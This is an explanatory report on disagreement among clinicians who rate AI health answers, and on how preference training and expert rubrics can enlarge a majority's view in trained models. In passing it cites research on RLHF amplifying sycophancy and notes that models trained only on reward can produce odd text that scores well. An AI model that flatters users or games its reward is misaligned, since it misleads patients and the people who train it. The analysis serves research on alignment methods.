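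The boundaries factor covers whether an answer makes clear what an AI can't do and when the user needs professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, Rater C explained that an answer earned a high mark only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, which few answers did. Rater A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy.

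This steady gap largely explains the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries. Three raters who each gave every answer the same mark, but a different mark from one another, would produce an alpha of about −0.5, so the negative value does not mean that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues also report negative alphas for empathy and the two harm factors and call them worse than chance, but the margins of error for all three include zero.

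They regard the disagreement over boundaries as a conflict of values that no redrafting could settle. Part of it may have a simpler cause in the wording of the scale. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which leaves no obvious score for an answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. Rater C seems to have gone by the first half of the description and Rater A by the second. Asking about disclaimers and overstepping separately would probably have removed much of the gap between their scores, since both psychiatrists could see whether a disclaimer was there. They might still have disagreed about how much its absence mattered.

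### Three outlooks and a confusing scale

In interviews, the raters described three outlooks. Rater A put safety first and generally passed answers that avoided harm, even if they offered little else. Rater B cared most about engagement, meaning whether the person would keep talking and seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. Rater C stressed cultural context, because an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another and a chatbot knows little about the user's circumstances.

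The scores fit these outlooks less neatly than the paper suggests, because it describes the harm scales in two opposite ways. In its method section and printed scales, 5 is the safest score, which on the severity scale means "No foreseeable harm". In its results section, higher scores mean more harm, so it concludes that Rater C found the answers both more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. The psychiatrists had the full scale descriptions on screen as they worked, so the printed version is the better guide. On that version, Rater C was the strictest about boundaries and empathy but saw less danger in the answers than either of the others, including Rater A, the safety-first psychiatrist.

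Reliability is low whether higher scores on the harm scales mean more harm or less, but Rater C no longer looks uniformly severe. The correlations between empathy and boundaries scores are also weaker evidence of distinct outlooks than they seem. The correlation was 0.90 for Rater B and 0.05 for Rater C, which the researchers take as a sign that the raters have different ideas about how the factors relate. But if a rater gives nearly every answer the same mark for boundaries, those marks will correlate little with her empathy scores, however she thinks about empathy.

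The study shows lasting differences between three psychiatrists, but it can't show that their professional traditions caused them, because only one psychiatrist represents each outlook. All three use CBT, and only Rater C also listed psychodynamic therapy. Nobody scored an answer twice, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to chance. The interviews took place after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have given principled reasons for what had been habit.

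The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. Their scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about hallucinations and about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference is small, but mistakes about suicide do far more harm than mistakes about ADHD.

### Narrower questions bring closer agreement

Clinicians can agree more closely than this when they judge AI answers about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between general-purpose chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians read each conversation and filled in a form with 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their answers were used to rate five aspects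 of safety. Alpha was 0.77, far higher than any figure from the three psychiatrists.

The clinicians were still not unanimous on about a quarter of the ratings. Their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which are at opposite ends of the scale. These disagreements may have been smaller than they look, because the worst item on the form decided the rating. Two clinicians who differed only over whether the chatbot had given a suitable crisis line could give opposite ratings.

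All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues drew on clinical guidelines and public comments when writing the form, so it reflected more than the company's own preferences. But its high alpha shows that trained colleagues can apply one standard consistently, and is little evidence of whether clinicians elsewhere would choose that standard.

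The same raters can also agree on one question and not on another. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters had an ICC of 0.82 for the stage a model had reached in recognising a problem, but only 0.28 for "psychoeducation", which normally means explaining a condition to the person who has it. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judging emotional-support answers had a kappa of 0.80 on soothing and 0.40 on endorsement. A single reliability figure for a whole panel can therefore hide the questions on which its members disagree most.

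Companies that publish agreement figures tend to give less detail than this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a mental-health answer was desirable. That would be a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if desirable and undesirable answers were equally common, and lower otherwise. OpenAI says measuring disagreement helps it see where professional opinions differ, but the announcement does not describe those differences.

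### What 186 physicians disagreed about

A much larger set of expert judgements comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well models answer health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese alternative, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by models. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets it. Points from one criterion can make up for failure on another.

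To check the model's grading, OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. For each verdict, a physician read a conversation and an answer, then decided whether the answer met one criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion.

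The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, which is low, though higher than the psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.269. The two measures are only loosely comparable.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in verdicts came from. The physician's identity explained 2.4%, so few physicians were generally strict or lenient. The criterion explained 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

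That last figure overstates the disagreement, because the calculation has no separate term for the answer being judged. If both physicians agree that a poor answer fails a criterion that most answers meet, their agreement also counts as unexplained variation. The disagreement rate implies that disagreement between physicians over the same answer accounts for about 60% of all variation. General strictness then accounts for still only about 4% of the disagreement.

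A result in the paper's limitations section matters more for inherited bias. When the analysis allowed each physician to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, these differences accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8% of all variation. That is more than three times the share for general strictness. It suggests that physicians have lasting habits in how they apply particular criteria, as Rater C did with disclaimers.

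### Missing facts and real medical uncertainty

Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas call uncertainty reducible if more information or clearer wording would resolve it, as when a user asks whether a painkiller is safe but doesn't mention a kidney disease. Uncertainty is irreducible if the evidence itself leaves doctors unsure.

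Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with reducible uncertainty, compared with 13.2% of cases with none. Missing or unclear information therefore multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Irreducible uncertainty made no measurable difference, with a rate of 13.4%. Rater B, one of the three psychiatrists, said that scoring an answer meant imagining who would receive it, and that another rater might imagine someone else. This could explain how missing information leads to disagreement.

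Developers can reduce this disagreement by giving raters fuller cases, but only modestly, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also did not hold the criterion constant. Physicians disagreed most about criteria on seeking context (30.0%) and least about those on hedging, or expressing suitable caution (19.2%). Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that an answer states the evidence is uncertain, so the result doesn't show that doctors agree on treatment when the evidence is unclear.

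### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Who was scoring made a large difference to the psychiatrists' scores but almost none to the HealthBench physicians' verdicts. This is partly because a strict rater can lower every mark on a five-point scale, but strictness changes a yes-or-no verdict only when an answer is near the borderline. The psychiatrists were also judging broad qualities such as empathy, and were chosen for their varied backgrounds. There were only three of them, so one unusual rater would strongly affect the result.

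The more important reason is that "physician identity" measures only how often a physician passes answers overall. If half the answers are directive and half exploratory, a psychiatrist who passes only the directive ones and another who passes only the exploratory ones will disagree on every answer. But each passes half, so physician identity explains none of the variation, and their disagreement is counted as unexplained.

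The HealthBench data make it hard to look for clashes between professional traditions. In 94.1% of cases exactly two physicians gave a verdict, so a disagreement is one vote against one and does not show which view is more common. The dataset identifies physicians only by anonymous codes and does not record which tradition they trained in. The researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician judged.

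Chance could also account for much of the unexplained disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast samples repeated their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. If physicians are as inconsistent about AI answers, averaging would remove much of the disagreement. To separate chance from differences between schools, physicians of known training would have to judge the same answers at least twice. Disagreements between schools would then recur with the same people on each side, while most chance disagreements would not.

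### Doctors' values and models' values

Doctors may also differ because they give different weight to a patient's wishes, safety or fairness. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared these priorities in doctors and general-purpose models by looking at their choices in 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, doctors can keep a very premature baby with severe brain bleeding on a ventilator, as the parents ask, or remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care. A model drafted the dilemmas from published cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed.

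Twenty-five physicians in the United States chose an option in every case. Twelve models available in January 2026 answered each case ten times. The researchers used four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). They labelled each option as promoting a value (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0), and subtracted the second option's labels from the first's to get a difference, Δ, for each value. They then fitted this equation to each doctor's or model's choices:

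log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, and each w shows how strongly a value influences the choice. Suppose the first option is to hold a psychiatric patient against his will, which violates his autonomy, and the second is to discharge him, which promotes it. The difference for autonomy is −2, so a doctor who gives autonomy a large weight will rarely choose the hold. A final step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

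The physicians often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Some pairs of physicians made the same choice in 82% of cases and others in only 38%. Taken together, their choices gave autonomy a share of 43.7%, beneficence 28.6%, nonmaleficence 14.8% and justice 12.9%.

Chandak and colleagues measured how far each model's shares were from these pooled figures and compared those distances with the individual physicians' distances. Eight of the twelve models were within the range that covered 95% of the physicians' distances. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, were outside it.

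All twelve models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, which a measure of distance alone does not show. Gemini 3 Pro gave autonomy the largest share of any model, 31.2%, but 17 of the 25 physicians gave it more. Six models gave it a smaller share than any physician did. A hospital could choose among several models that each resemble some doctor and still find that all of them give less weight to patients' wishes than its own staff do.

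The physicians' range is probably also too wide, because each physician answered a case only once and chance spreads out the individual estimates. When the researchers used a statistical model that allows for this, only Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were more likely to be inside the range than outside it.

The shares are rough estimates. When physicians labelled the options again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of labels, and the new labels changed the top value for six of the twelve models. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The panel was a convenience sample, mostly from academic hospitals. The study did not examine whether a doctor's priorities came from training, workplace or temperament, and it did not trace the source of the models' priorities. A model's priorities can also change from one version to the next. When the researchers tested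 GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, autonomy's share was 12.0%, about twice GPT-5.2's share, and the preferred option differed in six cases.

The models were much more consistent than the panel. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and the models were no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians most evenly. The instruction to choose does not fully explain this consistency, because ten of the models still recommended one of the two options about 99% of the time without it. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before settling on one. A patient who consulted several of these physicians about a disputed case would probably hear both recommendations, but a patient who asked one model repeatedly would usually get the same one.

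## How preference training enlarges a majority view

Preference training is a likely reason models answer disputed questions so consistently. At settings developers commonly use, it can make a model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred, even though nobody has decided that the minority is wrong.

For the same patient with moderate depression, Reply A suggests CBT and Reply B suggests psychodynamic therapy. A hundred psychiatrists compare the two, and 60 pick A. The mathematics predicts that a model trained on these choices will suggest CBT about 98% of the time, rather than 60%.

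### From votes to scores

The reward model turns these picks into a score for each reply, a for Reply A and b for Reply B. It uses the formula given earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the scores. The best-fitting gap is the one that makes the predicted chance equal to p, the share of raters who picked A:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), so a − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

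For a 60/40 split, the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The majority view has not been enlarged at this point, because anyone who knows the gap can convert it back to 60%.

### From scores to answers

Training then adjusts the main model to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The starting model is the model before preference training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. Developers include this penalty because a model trained only to maximise reward can start producing strange text that happens to score well. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

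Suppose the starting model gives Reply A with probability s and the new model gives it with probability q. With only two replies, the quantity to maximise is:

qa + (1 − q)b − β[q ln(q/s) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s))]

At the best value of q the slope is zero, so:

(a − b) − β[ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(s/(1 − s))] = 0

Putting in the score gap from the votes and rearranging gives:

q/(1 − q) = s/(1 − s) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

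The final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the panel's odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write this as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the trained model's, and p is the share of raters who prefer y. The sign ∝ means the probabilities still need scaling so that they add up to 1. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model.

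Training raises the panel's odds to the power 1/β, so a β of 1 would leave them unchanged. But Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, citing training recipes published between 2022 and 2024, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, so the odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 these become 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one, and the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

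### A panel split 60 to 40

The psychiatrists were much more evenly divided, with odds of 1.5 to 1, but 1.5^10 is still about 58. The table shows how often the fully trained model would suggest CBT, depending on β and on how often the starting model suggested it.

| Starting model suggests CBT | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39.1% | 96.1% | 99.93% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
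| 70% | 77.8% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

At β = 1, the starting model's lean determines which therapy the trained model suggests more often, but at β = 0.1 the panel's preference does, and the starting model hardly matters. The starting model would have to suggest psychodynamic therapy 98.3% of the time for the trained model to suggest both therapies equally often. A small majority of raters can therefore overturn a strong lean that came from the training texts. This is welcome only if the panel's preference is sounder than the lean it overturns.

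Splits like this are common in medicine. In nearly half of Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas, the physicians divided 70/30 or more evenly. If a model starts out giving two answers equally often, preference training at β = 0.1 on a 70/30 split leads it to give the majority's answer 99.98% of the time.

If a single expert supplies every comparison and always picks CBT, then p is 1, the odds are infinite, and the formula gives CBT 100% of the answers at any β, unless the starting model never suggested CBT. No finite gap between the scores fits these votes perfectly, so the gap keeps widening until training ends or a limit on the scores stops it.

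At β = 0.1 and from an even start, training on a panel with 40 dissenters in every hundred gives a result only 1.7 percentage points away from training on that single expert. Recruiting dissenters achieves little if they remain a minority and the developer doesn't change how training uses their votes.

Preference training can make one therapy more common even if raters never compare therapies directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same objective and finds that any trait over-represented among high-scoring answers becomes more common as training gets stronger. Psychiatrists might, for example, like replies that set out clear steps. If replies suggesting CBT tend to have clearer steps, training will increase the share of CBT even though nobody rated the therapy itself. The effect depends on which answers score well, so it would disappear if the best psychodynamic replies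 were just as clear.

### Preference collapse and its cause

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) had already described the problem in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They called its extreme form preference collapse, in which a model almost entirely disregards what a minority prefers. They focused on β = 1, where the exponent adds no distortion and the bias comes only from the starting model, and added that a smaller β makes the bias worse. If the starting model gives a reply zero probability, the penalty keeps it at zero however many raters prefer it.

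They measured how unevenly real starting models divide probability between replies, using two small general-purpose models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two replies and compared the probabilities the starting model gave them. One reply was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly.

This is weaker evidence about treatments than it may seem, because a model could strongly favour one wording over another and still suggest two therapies equally often across all wordings. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that length explains much of what they saw, since a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, which generally makes a long reply much less probable than a short one. The formula applies to whole therapies, as in the table above, only if replies that suggest the same therapy get roughly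 the same score.

Both teams attribute the enlarged majority view to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure comes from maximising average reward, and that the penalty only resists it. The formula supports the 2026 paper. Without any penalty, the model would always give the higher-scoring answer, even if the raters had split 51 to 49, as Xiao and colleagues themselves prove. The penalty does, however, carry over the starting model's lean. Raising β is therefore a poor remedy, because it reduces the majority's influence on the answers by increasing that of the original training texts.

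### Questions with more than two answers

Most clinical questions have several acceptable answers, and the treatment that most raters prefer does not always get the highest reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways that are not recorded in the reward model's input, such as where they trained, the model ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other candidates in a comparison.

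Suppose six of ten psychiatrists rank CBT first, CBT with an antidepressant second and an antidepressant alone last. The other four put the combination first, the antidepressant alone second and CBT alone last. Each row below shows how often a reply beats each of the others:

| Reply | Against CBT | Against the combination | Against the antidepressant | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT alone | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
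| CBT with an antidepressant | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Antidepressant alone | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Six out of ten psychiatrists prefer CBT to the combination, but the combination wins because nobody ranks it last. Training then enlarges its lead. If a model that starts out giving each answer equally often is trained with β = 0.1 on Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these votes, it gives the combination about 95% of the time and CBT nearly all the rest.

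Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability over strong support. This can be a sensible way to settle a disagreement, but it can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some raters love and others reject. A reply rooted in one school of therapy is more likely than general advice to divide a mixed panel of raters.

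The result also depends on which replies the raters see. Suppose the model writes four versions of the CBT reply and one version of each other reply, and raters choose at random between versions of the same advice. CBT's score is then 54% and the combination's is 52%, so CBT wins although no psychiatrist has changed her mind. A starting model that had learned mostly from texts about CBT could easily produce such a pool. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies, but the developer must define how similar two replies have to be to count as near-copies.

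Many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's pick before training the reward model. In this example CBT would win again, because it beats each rival by six votes to four. But the data would then record each of those results as unanimous, and no later step could recover the 40%.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the people affected. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose advice they badly need. If disagreement affected every answer in the same way, the reward model would rank answers by their average benefit. The ranking can go wrong when particular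 answers matter far more to a minority than to the majority, as they might for patients who have already tried CBT twice.

A reward model can at least show that its raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, using general chat data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores when the model learned from the helpfulness ratings alone, and 77% when it learned from the harmlessness ratings alone. When the researchers combined the two sets without marking which was which, the figure fell to 53%. A developer who saw such a drop in pooled clinical ratings would know to look for a split, though not whether professional tradition had caused it.

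### When the majority should win

The same arithmetic can be useful when raters make random errors. If each doctor identifies a drug's maximum safe dose correctly 80% of the time, a model trained on their ratings at β = 0.1 would give the right dose 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept that some extra weight on the majority removes this kind of error. They note that raters disagree 37% of the time in one of the datasets they used, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to chance.

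An 80/20 split in expert votes looks the same whether it divides careless doctors from careful ones or one school of therapy from another. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for a failure to take account of a minority's preferences when ethics requires it, and warns that designers can cause it by treating dissenting votes as noise to average out. Dissent about a drug's safe dose probably is noise, but dissent about psychodynamic therapy often reflects the view of a different school.

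Some apparent majorities result from careless rating. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from general-purpose data, and the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Training that enlarges majorities would have pushed the model firmly towards whichever verdict the developer recorded. Checking whether raters agree with themselves therefore matters more when β is small.

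### How closely real training follows the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, which real training does not reach. Developers usually stop early, partly because a model trained on the reward for too long gets worse. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because that end point is itself skewed.

Each psychiatrist normally rates different cases, so the reward model has to infer a 60/40 split from ratings of similar patients. It might learn instead that the dissenters favoured psychodynamic therapy mainly for patients with long-standing relationship problems. It would then score the two therapies differently for different patients, and much of the disagreement would become useful advice. However, Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank two answers in the opposite order to every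 rater.

Tests on general-purpose models fit the theory loosely. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often put more than 99% of their probability on the most common opinion. Slocum and colleagues found that DPO made a model more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested how evenly models could reproduce the values of people in different countries. In most configurations, preference training worsened the balance between countries or failed to improve it. These results all point towards narrower answers, but none confirms a figure such as 98.3%. To confirm one, researchers would have to train a model on feedback from a panel with a known split and count the model's recommendations.

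### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao and colleagues propose correcting this with preference matching regularisation, which replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability across answers. At the optimum, each answer gets the probability that the reward model's scores imply. A model trained on the 60/40 panel's feedback would give CBT answers 60% of the time and psychodynamic answers 40% of the time, whatever the starting model's probabilities were.

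Applying the method directly ruined the language of the smaller model, OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. The KL penalty had been keeping the text fluent. Without it, the model assigned probability to meaningless strings that the reward model had not been trained to score.

The researchers therefore used the new term only for replies to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability, and kept the old penalty for the rest. This restored readable text, but replies from neglected traditions are more likely to miss the correction. If the training texts rarely mention psychodynamic therapy, for example, replies that suggest it are more likely to fall below the probability threshold.

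They measured success by how far the model's preferences between pairs of replies diverged from the reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match. At β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B. Both models improved but were still far from a match. A model would also score 1.57 if it always gave a reply that, by the reward model's estimate, only 21% of raters would prefer.

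The paper's headline improvement of 41% for OPT-1.3B was obtained with β = 0.1. In these experiments the researchers divided the rewards by β before using them, which at that setting made the target much more lopsided than the original ratings. On that description, a 60/40 split would have become a target of 98.3% for the majority view, and a model that matched it perfectly would not have helped the minority.

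The correction also had drawbacks. At β = 1, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its average reply grew from 108 tokens (words or parts of words) to 254. Its output became less varied by the researchers' own measure, even though the method is meant to protect minority answers. They suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on replies that were already likely.

### Soft Preference Learning

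Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model but limit its influence. They observe that the KL penalty does two jobs, since it holds the model close to text that was likely before and also spreads probability across answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own setting, with β for closeness and α for spread. For two answers the optimum becomes:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

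Standard training is the case where α equals β. When α is 1, training preserves the panel's odds, and a small β limits the effect of the starting model's lean. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a panel split 60/40 in favour of CBT, a starting model that leaned 70/30 towards CBT would finish at 62% for CBT, and one that leaned 70/30 the other way would finish at 58% for CBT.

In tests on Mistral-7B, another small general-purpose model, the researchers compared Soft Preference Learning with the usual way of getting more varied answers, choosing each word more randomly. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than the usual method on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, and beat every alternative way of choosing words on six. Asked for a short story about a doctor, the standard model kept using the same name. Extra randomness changed the name but filled the text with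 non-words, whereas Soft Preference Learning produced more varied stories that were mostly readable.

A test on political opinions more closely resembles a dispute between professional traditions. Each model wrote 32 replies to each of 60 political statements, and another model scored how far each reply agreed with the statement. Doubling α relative to β produced a wider range of stances than standard training. But the researchers measured only the range, so the result does not show whether the stances appeared in the same proportions as among the raters.

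Greater variety helped the model when it had many attempts but made its first answer worse. On the hardest problems from a set of school mathematics questions, the model trained with Soft Preference Learning found the right answer within 128 attempts 58% of the time, against 49% for the standard model. On easy problems with only one attempt, it succeeded 24% of the time, against 34% for the standard model. Many attempts are useful to a mathematician who has a way to check the answers, but a hurried doctor will read only one.

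Those mathematics results come from a mild setting, with α only 10% larger than β. Under the formula, CBT would still get 97.6% of the answers for the 60/40 panel at this setting. Its share would fall to 88.4% if α were twice β, and to 60% if α were ten times β. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best between standard training and full proportionality, so a developer who wanted the panel's exact proportions would have to accept lower quality. It is also unclear whether a model that picks a therapy at random in those proportions would serve a patient well.

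### Shared leans and expert data

Neither correction helps if the raters all lean the same way. A panel of CBT therapists that votes 95 to 5 for CBT would, at best, produce a model that suggests CBT 95% of the time. *BA-DPO* (2026) proposes a version of direct preference optimisation meant to reduce the influence of raters' systematic biases. But comparisons can reveal only how raters differ from one another, not how far they all lean together, so the developer has to declare in advance which features of an answer count as bias. The developer can easily do this for a preference for long answers, but would have to settle the dispute between the schools before doing it for a preference for CBT.

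There appears to be no published trial of Soft Preference Learning or matching regularisation on expert ratings. Both teams used general chat data, some of it rated by an AI system, and small models that are now well out of date. A proper trial would need a clinical panel whose members had trained in different schools. It would train one model on their votes by the standard method and another with a correction, then compare how often each model put each therapy first. Doctors would also check the answers for errors, since a correction that protects minority opinions could protect minority mistakes. The developer would need to have kept every individual vote, because minority opinions cannot be recovered from a file that records only the majority's choice.

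## When experts write the scoring criteria

A rubric puts an expert's reasons in writing, so anyone who reads it can find a line that gives points for recommending cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and object to it. A reward model trained on experts' comparisons of answers has no such line. But a rubric can also spread one clinician's preference further than votes do, because a model applies it to every answer and no other expert's vote offsets it.

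### One criterion, applied thousands of times

Suppose a psychiatrist who trained in CBT writes this rubric for the patient with moderate depression:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 5 |
| Recommends CBT first | 4 |
| Explains how long treatment takes to work | 2 |
| Asks what the patient would prefer | 1 |

A model grader, a language model that marks other models' replies, decides which criteria each reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the 12 available. Reply A suggests CBT, meets the first three criteria and scores 0.92. Reply B is otherwise just as good but suggests psychodynamic therapy, and it scores 0.58.

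The model in training writes a batch of answers to the same question, say eight like Reply A and eight like Reply B. The training program then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − batch average) / standard deviation of the batch's scores

The average here is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so each CBT answer gets an advantage of +1 and each psychodynamic answer gets −1. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, then repeats the process with a new batch.

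The number of points matters less than the psychiatrist might expect. If she had given the CBT criterion one point instead of four, the gap between scores and the standard deviation would have shrunk in proportion, leaving the advantages at +1 and −1. Real answers also differ in other ways, which weakens this effect. But once the model consistently meets the easy criteria, the disputed one accounts for more of the remaining difference in scores.

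With 1,000 questions about depression and 16 answers to each, the grader applies one expert's scoring criterion 16,000 times. When a hundred psychiatrists compared two replies, 40 could vote for the one recommending psychodynamic therapy, but a criterion written by one expert has the same effect as a unanimous panel.

### Criteria copied from a reference answer

Expert time is expensive, so a model often writes the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the method that later teams built on. They gave GPT-4o about 20,000 medical questions, each with a reference answer, and asked it to write criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A small general-purpose model then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The researchers tried both adding up points, as above, and having the grader read the whole rubric and give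 one mark out of ten. The single mark worked slightly better overall.

A rubric made this way takes on the preferences in the reference answer. In one of the paper's examples, a man has dangerously acidic blood, and the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate he needs in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates 780 milliequivalents for a full correction but recommends starting with about 150 for safety. GPT-4o turned "about 150" into an essential criterion, although it was told to use the reference "only as guidance". A doctor who preferred a different cautious starting dose would fail that criterion, even if she had good reasons.

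### Where ClinAlign loses the minority view

Doctors played a much larger part in ClinAlign, for which Lyu and colleagues collected 7,034 medical questions from real users, each with two chatbot answers. Three physicians independently picked the better answer in each pair. They all agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, about 3,150.

The team treated the majority's pick as the clinicians' consensus. GPT-5.1 drafted 7 to 20 criteria from the question, both answers and the winning pick. One physician suggested corrections and another checked them, and they repeated this until both agreed. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

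The vote removes the minority view before GPT-5.1 drafts any criteria. The model isn't told that one physician preferred the other answer, or why. The reviewing physicians could restore a missing approach, but they had little time to look for one. The 111 physicians worked 632 hours in total, or about five and a half minutes per case. If that figure covers all their work, those minutes included three votes, a review and a check.

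Three votes are also a poor measure of professional opinion. If a profession is split 60/40, a majority of three will favour the less popular side 35% of the time. Across thousands of cases, the minority's view would therefore survive in about a third of the rubrics.

The team grouped similar criteria and had GPT-5.1 condense roughly 60 at a time into one sentence, repeating this until few enough remained for physicians to edit. A view found in a third of the criteria can easily be lost in a one-sentence summary. GPT-5.1 then used the resulting 119 principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions, without physicians writing or revising them.

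The principles printed in the paper are mostly about communication, such as when to send someone to emergency care or how to admit uncertainty. Any inherited bias would therefore probably affect how cautious an answer sounds more than which therapy it recommends. Doctors disagree about caution too, as the three psychiatrists did about disclaimers.

The physicians' revisions modestly raised test scores. On the hardest part of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, a small general-purpose model rose from 5.2% to 21.2% after training on the draft rubrics and to 22.9% after training on the revised ones. The difference was larger on the full test, where the model scored 46.9% with the drafts and 51.0% with the revised rubrics.

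### How much depends on the grader

Two graders using the same rubric can mark the same answer differently. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small general-purpose model on the medical rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues, changing only the grader. On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 25.7%. The trained copies' scores ranged from 29.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the grader to 33.9% with GPT-4o-mini. The choice of grader therefore accounted for up to half of the gain from training.

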